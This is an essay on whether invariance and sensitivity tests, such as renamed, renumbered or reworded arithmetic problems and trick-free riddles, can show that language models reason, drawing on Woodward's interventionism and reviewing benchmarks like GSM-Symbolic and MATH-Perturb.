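Woodward argues largely from examples. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Nancy Cartwright (2003) complained that philosophers generally either assumed the link between invariance and causation or supported it with loose arguments. She explicitly defined intervention, invariance and causal claim, in two senses each, and proved for both that invariance picks out correct causal claims, given certain assumptions about the causal system. Whether invariance is a reliable guide therefore depends on what we mean by the terms and on whether the system under study meets those assumptions.

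Whatever definitions we choose, we can detect a false causal claim only if the right interventions are available. Let p be the air pressure, b the barometer reading and w the strength of the storm, and suppose that, suitably scaled, b = p and w = p. Then w = b is also true, although barometers do not cause storms. If b can vary only because p varies, w = b holds under every change we can make, so we cannot detect that it is false as a causal claim. Now suppose a second cause, u, such as a hand on the needle, also affects the barometer, so that b = p + u. Any nonzero u makes w = b false, while w = p still holds. We can identify the wrong equation only because u changes b without changing p.

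Word problems seldom allow such a clean separation of structure and surface. To turn an addition into a subtraction, a writer has to change some words, and those words are part of F. Suppose that every subtraction problem in a test contains "gave away" and no addition problem does. A model that subtracts whenever it meets "gave away" will respond correctly to every change of structure. We could catch it with a problem like "Oliver gave away 5 kiwis and has 20 left. How many did he start with?" The phrase suggests subtraction, but the answer is 20 + 5 = 25. Without such problems, the structure test cannot distinguish a model that responds to the operation from one that responds to the words that usually go with it, no matter how many items the test contains.

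### An early experiment with this design

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, combined both tests in one experiment. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. They separate the numbers N, the operations O, the surface wording (F above, S in their paper), the correct result G and the model's answer R. In their account, the numbers and operations affect a good solver's answer only through the correct result. If the numbers or the wording affect the answer in some other way, the model is brittle.

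They measure the unwanted influence of the numbers by changing them in ways that keep the result the same. For example, 12 and 13 might become 10 and 15, which still add up to 25. Any change in the model's answer is then a *direct effect* of the numbers. They also choose numbers that alter the result, such as 14 and 13, to estimate the *total effect*, which should be large. For the text, they swap in another story with the same operations, or one with different operations. They could not change the operations while keeping all the wording, so they compare the two text effects to gauge indirectly how much the operations matter.

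The size of an effect is either the share of cases in which the model's top answer changes, or the relative change in the probabilities it assigns. Suppose an intervention changes the correct result from 25 to 27, and the probability of 25 falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while the probability of 27 rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The relative changes are (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5 and (0.5 − 0.05)/0.05 = 9, and the score is their average, 7.

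Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on thirteen GPT-type models, using 437 templates for two-number problems and whole numbers up to 300. The two measures gave conflicting results for the middle-sized models. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the total effect of the numbers on the probabilities was about 1,000 times the direct effect, yet the model's top answer changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The largest GPT-3 models did much better. For Davinci-003, one of these models, the direct and total effects of the numbers on the top answer differed by 84%, and those of the text by 76%.

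Stolfo and colleagues then tried problems with three numbers. Davinci-003's top answer now changed in 87% of cases where the correct result had not, up from 17%. Ordinary mistakes could produce this jump without any new sensitivity to irrelevant details. Suppose a model is right with probability q on each problem, independently, and never makes the same mistake twice. Its answers to two problems with the same result will then differ with probability 1 − q², which is 17% at an accuracy of 91% and 87% at an accuracy of 36%. So the jump is about what we would expect if the model were simply bad at three-number sums, and they find that accuracy follows a similar trend to the effects they measured.

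The top-answer measure also doesn't check whether answers are correct. A model that always adds one to the correct result would change its answer exactly when the result changed, so it would score perfectly on both effects while getting every problem wrong. The structure test stated above is stricter because it requires the new answer to be a(s′), not just different from the old one.

Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, shows why the two effects should be measured together. It was less easily distracted than LLaMA, but it also responded less when the right answer changed, and the gap between the two effects hardly grew, from 9.0% to 9.5%. Someone who ran only the surface test would have seen this as progress.

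González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked models counterfactual questions as well as direct ones, and found that the direct questions overstated how good GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were at simple arithmetic. They scored the models on two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. The scores have dated more than the design, because the models are now several generations old and the experiment read each answer from the probabilities for a single token, which left no room for a chain of thought.

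Averages like these can hide mistakes. If a model wrongly calls a cause necessary in ten cases and wrongly calls one unnecessary in ten others, the errors cancel. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore checks the model's judgements of necessity and sufficiency case by case.

Later experiments applied the same contrast between surface and structure to harder mathematics. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares a deeper "kernel" rewrite of a problem with four ways of renaming things in it. Renaming lowered most models' scores by no more than a few points. The kernel rewrite lowered o3 from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. These models were therefore fairly stable under renaming but noticeably worse at following the mathematics. The paper rightly adds that the size of a drop does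 not establish its cause, since a rewritten problem could, for example, be harder.

### Is more invariance always better?

In Woodward's theory, a generalisation must hold under some interventions to explain anything, and it explains more if it holds under a wider range of them. The generalisation about Clinton's coins holds under no interventions, so it explains nothing. Hooke's law fails if someone stretches the spring too far or heats it too much, but it still explains the force within its range. Woodward illustrates the differences in degree with an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. A driver could measure how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the pedal. The relation would be useful, but a hill, a headwind or a tune-up would break it. The engineering principles behind the engine would still hold in all these cases, so they explain more.

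This comparison is easy because any change that disrupts the principles also disrupts the pedal rule, while some changes disrupt only the pedal rule. Often neither range contains the other. One model might handle any wording but only small numbers, while another handles any numbers but only plain wording. Woodward's ranking doesn't generally settle which is more invariant, though he thinks researchers in each science learn from experience to treat certain changes as especially important. Benchmark designers who average results over both kinds of change are implicitly deciding how important each kind is.

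Woodward (1997) also warns, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, that invariance is not the same as applying to many systems. The explanation of one spring's force depends on what would happen to that spring, and other springs may behave differently. Similarly, if one model follows changes in structure, another model's failure to do so does not count against it.

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, denies that a wider range of invariance always makes an explanation deeper. His example is Kepler's law that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. We could derive it from a general theorem about angular momentum, from which we can also work out how the areas would change if a sideways force acted on the planet. Newton derives the law from less. He divides the orbit into short steps of equal duration. With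 no force, the planet would move in a straight line and sweep out triangles of equal area. The sun's pull, however strong, shifts the end of each step parallel to the line between the sun and the planet, so the triangle keeps the same base and height, and therefore the same area.

Imbert thinks Newton's explanation is better because it leaves out what is irrelevant. The two are not comparable by Woodward's standard, since each answers questions that the other cannot. Imbert instead measures depth by the range of circumstances in which the fact to be explained would still hold, which he calls strict invariance.

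This is probably the best philosophical defence of surface tests. Learning that a model would still have answered 190 with other names, in another order, and with a remark about small kiwis helps explain its answer by removing irrelevant details from the explanation. But Imbert warns that his measure cannot stand alone, because then the best explanation of any fact would be the fact itself. We also need independent grounds for thinking that the remaining details are relevant. In Newton's case, a valid derivation from physical principles provides those grounds. Nobody has such a derivation for a large language model, so one of the few ways to get such grounds is to change the problem's structure and see how the answer changes. Imbert also accepts that Woodward's wider invariance is more useful for controlling a system, and people who rely on a model mostly want to know what it will do with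 the next, different problem.

Blanchard and colleagues raise a separate difficulty, which is that a claim can become more stable in two ways. The first, which they call breadth, is to hold in more circumstances. "This gene causes risk-taking" is more stable than "this gene causes bungee-jumping" because it also holds in places with nowhere to bungee-jump. The second, which they call guidance, is to specify a condition that a vaguer claim leaves out. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is more stable than the same claim about cholesterol in general, even though both hold in exactly the same circumstances.

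Claims about models can improve in the same two ways. Suppose a model adds up fruit correctly unless someone mentions the size of the fruit. We could report that it "adds up fruit correctly when the problem contains no remarks about size", and this claim would survive many more tests even though the model had not improved. Narrowing a claim after each failure gives researchers useful guidance, but only changing the model can make it succeed in more circumstances.

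### From explaining an answer to calling it reasoning

If a model passes both tests over a wide range, then by Woodward's standard we can explain its answers by citing the structure of the problems. Does it follow that the process is reasoning?

Philosophers have tried a similar step for human beliefs. Someone may have good reasons for a belief but hold it only out of wishful thinking. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, uses interventions to say what it takes to believe something *because of* one's reasons. Roughly, intervening on each reason must make a difference to the belief, and the reasons must be enough to sustain the belief if we remove its other direct causes. This comes close to Boghossian's demand that a thinker draw the conclusion because of the premises, but it doesn't require the thinker to have the thought that the premises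 support the conclusion.

McCain then considers Sally, who believes p and "if p then q" and infers q by an invalid rule that happens to give the right result here. Changing either premise would change her conclusion, just as it would for someone who used modus ponens. McCain can separate the two cases only by adding a variable for Sally's recognition that modus ponens is a good way to reason. Intervening on that variable doesn't change her belief in q, so her belief does not rest on it. Nothing in the wording of a problem corresponds to such a variable, but a tester with only questions and answers can look for premises on which the two rules disagree. For instance, a rule that infers q from "if p then q" alone would still yield q when p is false, while modus ponens would not. If the rules agree on every problem in the test, the tester cannot tell from the answers which one was used.

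Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, objects to McCain with a case much like a perturbation test. Chet, an employer, correctly judges that Trayvon's job application is weak, and he bases his judgement on the evidence in the file. But he would have judged the same file differently if it had a white applicant's name on it, and he doesn't know he is biased. Flowerree concludes that Chet is not reasoning well, and that we see this only by asking what he would have done with other names.

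The case supports the surface test, since changing a name exposes a fault behind a correct answer. It does not support the inference, which many researchers draw, that failing such a test shows an absence of reasoning. Chet reads a file, weighs schools and experience, and reaches a conclusion, so he is reasoning, though badly. Stolfo and colleagues say they do not claim to know how people solve these problems, and their ideal solver, who ignores surface wording, may not describe people very well. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) cites psychological research in which even experienced solvers often used surface cues to find a method.

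The strict criterion also departs from Woodward by requiring correct answers under *every* change that preserves structure. He requires a generalisation to hold only under *some* interventions. A model that adds three numbers reliably and thirty numbers badly is like a spring that behaves regularly until it is stretched too far. Woodward's theory would let us explain the model's answers by the structure of the problem within the range where the model works. The stricter requirement therefore needs some other justification.

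Invariance also depends on the choice of variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism has trouble selecting explanations at the right level and can end up recommending ones so abstract that they are almost empty. This problem arises easily for language models. If X is the entire text of the prompt and the model has no randomness, its answer is a fixed function of X, and this relation holds under every intervention on the text. The same is true of a program that only looks up stored answers. When we choose S instead of X, we assume that a reasoner responds to logical structure and quantities, and that assumption does not come from Woodward's theory.

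It did not supply the standard of correctness either. If a spring departs from Hooke's law, we revise our description of the spring, but if a model departs from a(S), we say the model made a mistake. We can say so only because arithmetic determines the correct answer.

In 2000 Woodward presented interventionism as an account of what causation is, and not only of how to find causes. *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* (2015) shifts the emphasis, defending it as a contribution to method instead of a set of theses about the metaphysics of causation. The methodological version applies quite easily to language models, since we can use it to find out whether structure or surface drives the answers. The stronger version would at most establish that structure *causes* the answers, and many causes involve no reasoning. Within its range, the spring multiplies every stretch by 200, whatever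 its colour or location, so it passes both tests without reasoning about multiplication.

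## Which changes should leave the answer alone, and which should change it?

Arithmetic fixes the correct answer to a word problem, so it also fixes what should happen to that answer when someone changes the problem. Let f(x) be a solver's answer to problem x, and let t be a change to the problem. A correct solver satisfies

f(t(x)) = r(f(x)),

where r is the change that t makes to the correct answer. In the kiwi problem, Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, 190 in all. If t renames him Amina, r does nothing and the formula reduces to f(t(x)) = f(x), which is invariance. If t raises Friday's number to 45, r adds 3, because Friday's number counts once for Friday and twice for Sunday. Mathematicians call the general property equivariance.

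Often r depends on more than the old answer. If t changes "twice" to "half", the answer to the kiwi problem falls from 190 to 44 + 58 + 22 = 124. A problem with 40 on Friday and 70 on Saturday also has the answer 190, but the same change lowers it to 130. So a tester usually has to solve the new problem to know what r does.

A solver whose answers are always one too high can satisfy the formula and still be wrong. But if a solver gets the original problem right, so that f(x) = a(x), and also satisfies the formula, then f(t(x)) = r(a(x)) = a(t(x)), and it gets the new problem right too. So it makes sense to start from problems that a model already solves, though doing so opens a loophole.

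### A program that always answers 7

A program that prints "7" whatever the question is perfectly invariant, since f(t(x)) = f(x) for every change t. Its low accuracy on a mixed set of problems would reveal the fault. But if the tester starts only from problems the program solves, which all have the answer 7, the program will stay correct under every new name, paraphrase and reordering, and will score 100% on a thousand such tests. A single change that makes the correct answer 8 would show that the program ignores the question.

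Some real models have behaved a little like this. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which covers the experiment by Stolfo and colleagues described earlier, notes that the smallest GPT-2 models reacted little to interventions. Someone who tested only irrelevant changes could have mistaken this insensitivity for robustness.

Sensitivity tests also have a loophole if they accept any new answer, because a program that prints random numbers will nearly always pass.

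The two kinds of test work best in closely matched pairs. If five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, Oliver still has 190. If five were rotten and he threw them away, he has 185. A model that subtracts whenever the question contains "but five of them" will get the first version wrong, while one that has learned to ignore such remarks will fail on the second.

### One problem, eight changes

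Each change below starts from the original kiwi problem.

| Change | New version | Correct answer | What it adds to the task | Shortcut it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Oliver becomes Amina | 190 | Almost nothing | Recalling the answer to this exact text |
| Wording | "Gathers" for "picks", "double" for "twice" | 190 | A slightly wider vocabulary | Reacting to particular words |
| Sentence order | Sunday comes first, then Saturday, then Friday | 190 | Waiting for a number that comes later | Doubling the first number in the text (218) |
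| Numbers | 45 on Friday | 193 | Different sums | Recalling 190 |
| Added condition | He throws away five rotten kiwis | 185 | Deciding whether a new fact matters | Skipping added remarks (190) |
| Reversed question | The total is 190; how many on Friday? | 44 | Working backwards | Adding every number in the text (248) |
| Changed rule | All the numbers are in base nine | 212 | Following an unfamiliar rule | Adding in base ten out of habit (190) |
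| Harder encoding | Every word is spelled backwards | 190 | Decoding the text | Relying on the usual layout |

In base nine, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the only digits are 0 to 8. Sunday's number is 88, as before. The last digits add up to 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, which is two nines and 2 left over, so we write 2 and carry 2. Then 4 + 5 + 8 + 2 = 19, which is two nines and 1 left over, so the total is 212. A model that answers 190 has used the digit 9, which doesn't exist in base nine.

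Researchers have tried most of these changes on a large scale. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) traces the practice to CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software that included changes that shouldn't affect the output. Later benchmarks inserted irrelevant sentences, enlarged the numbers, or shuffled premises whose order doesn't matter logically. Shuffling alone lowered accuracy on deductive problems by more than 30%.

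The fourth column of the table matters because a model can fail on what the change adds to the task. Renaming Oliver adds almost nothing, so added difficulty can hardly explain a failure there. Yet *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that new names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", flipped between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers of three openly available models. The format changes had a larger effect than the name changes.

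Encoding a problem in a harder form adds a lot to the task. Golikov and colleagues applied 13 structural changes to problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. All the models did fairly well when words were substituted. But Nemotron-7B lost 53% of its accuracy on average across the 13 changes, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, although most of the other closed models did well. Without a further check, we can't tell whether a model that failed got the mathematics wrong or never decoded the question.

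In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) complicated university-level problems by inserting expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax), so the correct answer stayed the same. They confirmed that the models could simplify each expression on its own. Most models still did substantially worse when the expressions appeared inside a problem, so the drop came from the added complexity of the whole problem rather than from an unfamiliar identity.

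Rewording can also make a problem easier. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, picking the best allowed rewrite of each problem after seeing the results raised the success rate to between 80.0% and 86.4%. A model that fails on one wording may therefore still be able to solve the problem, and testers who sample only a few wordings can underrate or overrate it.

### Old answers to new questions

When a change should alter the answer but a model still gives the old one, we learn more than from an ordinary mistake, because the error suggests where the answer came from. The best-known case is the surgeon riddle, in which a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon looks at the boy and says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

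In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, reworded the riddle to state outright that the boy's father was the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The researchers also altered a standard medical ethics case in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. Even when the text said that the parents had agreed, many models recommended overriding their refusal. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures when the mother dies in the crash, or when the text stresses that the surgeon is a man.

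The surgeon riddle is so famous that it could be a special case. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so solving it only takes counting the days.

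They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people.

| | Original riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models looked for a trick in about half of the riddles that had none. To see whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models could do this for up to 43% of the riddles. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Greater general ability should raise both scores, so this is good evidence that recall caused some of the failures.

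However, the experiment tested only quick answers. None of the models used its extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles. A question such as "How is this possible?" also suggests that something needs explaining, so looking for a catch is not unreasonable. Fascendini and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that even if the habit is statistically sensible, the models are not checking whether the content calls for it. I think they are right on that point, since the same wording misled far fewer people.

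More reasoning before the answer seems to help. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new correct answer. The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, GPT-4o got 29.5% right, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better but still got only 59.7%. There were 48 variants that only o3 solved and 3 that only GPT-4o solved. These are different models, so reasoning time may not account for the whole gap.

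Greater size may not help in the same way. *MedEinst* (2026) tests diagnosis with cases that resemble a common illness but contain a detail pointing to a different one. It found no meaningful relation between a model's size and its resistance to the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than weaker models on ordinary cases, but on the misleading ones it wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than they did. A strong association between symptoms and a common illness helps in ordinary cases, which may be why it is hard to override.

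### Old methods for new problems

A model can also give a new answer while still using the old method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *MATH-Perturb*. They had twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark based on American school competitions. The original method still works in the simple version, but a small edit makes it fail in the hard version. Both versions have a new answer, so a model can't pass either by repeating the old one.

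| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

If testers had stopped at the simple version, o1-mini would have looked completely robust. But its drop on the hard version does not by itself show over-invariance, because the annotators deliberately made those problems harder, and any solver, human or machine, does worse on harder problems. The same objection applies to *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites problems to make them harder and treats the resulting drops, including GPT-5's, as a sign of poor robustness.

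Huang and colleagues therefore read the mistakes. In one problem, three of the ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give talks. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version puts the speakers in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third, so the second speaker has to be in the middle. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 10 × 2 = 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit consecutively", applied the old solution and answered 1/12.

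Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each model and estimated that this kind of carry-over caused 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few cases, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. They also counted how often a model answered the hard version with the correct answer to the original. These cases made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models. So a tester who looks only for old answers will miss most of the cases in which a model wrongly reuses an old method.

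Showing the models the original problem with its solution helped little on the hard versions. Most models gained less than 5%, and in the large commercial models it fixed many errors but caused almost as many new ones. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that worked examples helped somewhat more on subtly altered school problems, but a gap of more than 30% remained between the altered problems and the originals.

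### How deep does a change go?

MATH-Perturb has two levels of change, and RE-IMAGINE, a testing system from Microsoft, has three. Lawrence's *A Ladder of Reasoning* explains these three by analogy with the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The rungs of Pearl's ladder, from lowest to highest, are seeing which things occur together, predicting the effects of actions, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different.

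- Observe: the model answers the original benchmark question, which it may have met in training.
- Mutate: the system changes the question itself, for example by giving it new numbers or adding useless information.
- Imagine: the model sees the original question together with a revision to one of its facts, and has to work out what follows.

For the kiwi problem, an "imagine" question might add, "Suppose instead that on Sunday he picked half of Friday's number", which makes the answer 124. RE-IMAGINE produces such questions in bulk by translating a problem into a short computer program, altering the program and translating it back into English. Running the altered program gives the correct answer. Language models do some of the translating, so the pipeline includes checks such as back-translation and manual review.

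Scores fell from level to level on benchmarks of mathematics, causal questions and computer code. Models did worse on "imagine" questions with two steps than on original questions with six, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. Lawrence attributes success at the lowest level to statistical recall. That may be partly true, but an "imagine" question also contains a fact and its correction, and the model has to work out which parts of the story the correction replaces. A model that solved the original by reasoning could still fail at this extra task.

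The levels also do not separate tests of invariance from tests of sensitivity. The "Mutate" level includes adding useless remarks, which does not change the answer, and changing the numbers, which usually does. A tester who reports one score per level could therefore miss that a model handles one kind of change well and the other badly.

Another approach keeps the question and changes the rules behind it. Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), whose eleven tasks included addition in base nine. Column addition works the same way in every base except for the number at which we carry, so a model that has learned the general method should only need to replace ten with nine. The models of the time did better than chance under the unfamiliar rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones. The study also used simple questions to check that the models had understood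 the new rule, since misunderstanding it could also lead to a wrong sum.

Adding in base nine is a demanding test of whether a model's procedure is general, but a poor test of whether it reasons in base ten, since many people who add reliably in base ten would struggle in base nine. A change that seems superficial to a person can also be hard for a model. In ASyMOB, anyone who can solve a problem written with letters can solve the numerical version by substituting the numbers at the end, yet Shalyt and colleagues found that models often did worse on the numerical version.

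### Why should one ability bring others with it?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that some mental abilities come together. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this the systematicity of thought and explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts that can recombine according to rules. They doubted that neural networks without such parts could explain systematicity.

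Gareth Evans had already proposed a related principle, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F, they must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. Someone who could think about Amina and could think "Oliver has 44 kiwis", but could not think "Amina has 44 kiwis", would not really have the concept of having 44 kiwis.

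These principles support sensitivity tests as well as invariance tests. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis. If Amina picks twice as many as Oliver, she picks 88. If Oliver picks twice as many as Amina, she picks 22. Swapping the names reverses the relation, so the answer must change. A system that registered only which words occur, and not how they fit together, would treat the two relations alike.

Neural networks have a mixed record here. Fascendini and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lake and Baroni, in which networks learned a set of commands without learning rules that applied to new combinations. They also cite the later finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". But that failure concerns what a model stores during training. When "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually work out the reverse.

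Systematicity also requires less than invariance tests do. It concerns which thoughts someone can have, and a person can think that Amina has 193 kiwis and be wrong. Evans limits his principle to concepts the thinker already has, so it does not imply that someone who has never heard of base nine can calculate in it. The two principles give us good reason to expect a reasoner to cope with new names and swapped roles, but hardly any to expect it to read text spelled backwards.

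### The task decides which changes matter

Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the task. Replacing Oliver's name with a five-letter one makes no difference to how many kiwis he has. But if the question is how many letters are in the name of the person who picked them, the same edit changes the answer from 6 to 5. In the formula, the change t is the same for both tasks, but r is different.

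This suggests that a reasoner should respond to a difference between two problems if and only if the structure of the task makes it relevant to the answer. We therefore need an account of the task before we can use invariance to define reasoning about it.

Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about arguments from a model's failures. These arguments assume that a model with some ability should succeed robustly on every type of task for which that ability suffices, so we have to know which tasks those are. They also find it unclear how much a new version must differ from the training data before success on it counts as evidence of more than familiarity.

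People can disagree about which answer is correct. They can dispute whether a distractor, such as the remark about small kiwis, is really irrelevant, and riddles leave even more room for disagreement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues have a puzzle in which a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet. The traditional answer to this kind of puzzle is that the river is frozen. The open question allowed too many answers, so they rewrote the ending to ask whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the standard answer to each riddle, but found that some had other valid solutions. Accepting those raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

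In mathematics the correct answer is seldom in doubt, and the disagreement is about whether a change leaves the *method* alone. Shalyt and colleagues give a clear example. To integrate x²eˣ, a student can use integration by parts, which gives

∫ x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2).

They count replacing eˣ with e^(Fx), where F is any positive number, as a perturbation of the same problem, since it adds only one easy substitution. Replacing x² with x^(2B) looks like an equally small change, but they count it as a new problem because the general answer requires the incomplete gamma function, which many students never meet. If B is 1, though, the old method still works, so the value of one symbol can determine whether the problem is new.

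Even in elementary arithmetic, changing a number can change which method is practical. We can find the last digit of 7³ by calculating 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, which ends in 3. Multiplying out 7²⁰²⁶ by hand is impractical, but the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ is 9.

Whether this change creates a new problem depends on the solver's method. Someone who already uses the cycle sees only a new number, but someone who multiplies now needs a new idea. MATH-Perturb's annotators would call it a new problem, since one of their ways of making a hard version was to enlarge a number until brute force became impractical. GSM-Symbolic treats new numbers as leaving the problem essentially the same, which is reasonable for simple arithmetic word problems.

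"Same structure" can mean that two problems share a definition, or that one method solves both. If a solver gets 343 by repeated multiplication but gets stuck on 7²⁰²⁶, that failure does not show that it found 7³ without reasoning. Before testers treat a failure as evidence against reasoning, they need to say which method they think the model would use if it reasoned, and check that this method would still work on the changed problem.

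## Do accuracy drops on altered mathematics problems show that models do not reason?

In October 2024 a team at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark that includes the kiwi problem. The team altered school arithmetic problems, found that language models became less accurate, and proposed that the models cannot reason logically. Other researchers have since redone the paper's statistics, repeated parts of the study and built new tests from the 100 questions it used, so we can now check most of the steps from the lower scores to that conclusion.

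### What the Apple team found

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and conditions to keep each answer a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test (5,000 questions in total). They read ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models solved. They tested 25 models, most of them small open ones, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

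Scores varied between versions, with Gemma2-9B's best and worst results more than 12 points apart. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of its scores on the new versions. Changing only the names had a small effect, changing the numbers a larger one, and changing both the largest.

They also made questions longer. In one original question, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

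Finally, they added remarks like the one about Oliver's small kiwis. They called this set GSM-NoOp because the remarks require no operation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
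| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The "65%" that people often quote is Phi-3-mini's drop in accuracy on the distractor set. Its accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, from solving most of the questions to solving fewer than one in five.

### From lower scores to "no reasoning"

The argument is that every version of a question needs the same steps, so a pupil who understood the mathematics would not do worse when a name changed from Oliver to Amina. The models did do worse, so Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model looks for similar questions in its training data and imitates their solutions. This would explain why the originals were easiest, since some of them may have been in that data. It would also explain why the distractors caused errors, since training questions rarely contain useless information and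 a model therefore learns to turn every statement into a calculation.

All the results fit this hypothesis. Treating them as evidence that the models do not reason depends on four further claims: that the drops are larger than chance would produce, that the altered questions are no harder than the originals, that the added remarks are irrelevant, and that a reasoning system would not lose accuracy in this way.

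### How large a drop could chance produce?

If a model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, independently, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions, that is about 2.2 percentage points at 95% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 5 at 50%. A fall from 95% to 92% could therefore arise by chance between two equally hard sets of 100 questions. Writing 50 new versions of each question doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the original score still comes from only one version of each.

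*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) applies this reasoning to GSM-Symbolic. Gemma2-9B has an accuracy of 79%, so its scores on different versions should have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The reported figure was 3.0. The highest and lowest of fifty scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 or 13 points is unremarkable. The spread also grew as questions got longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming harder, but p(1 − p) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, so we would expect a wider spread for any model that was getting more questions wrong.

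Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new names and numbers when tested individually, and one did significantly better. There was weak evidence of a general decline. The ICLR Blogposts analysis tested for one using a single model from each of seven families, to avoid counting near-copies. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. But every model did significantly worse on the distractor set.

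Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix, accepting that their drops on new names and numbers are not significant under these assumptions but rejecting the assumptions. A pupil who can do every primary-school question and no secondary-school question will score exactly ten every time on a test with ten of each, whereas treating each answer as a fair coin toss predicts a variance of 5. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a "true reasoner" should likewise either always solve a given question or always fail it, whatever names it uses, which Gemma2-9b did not do.

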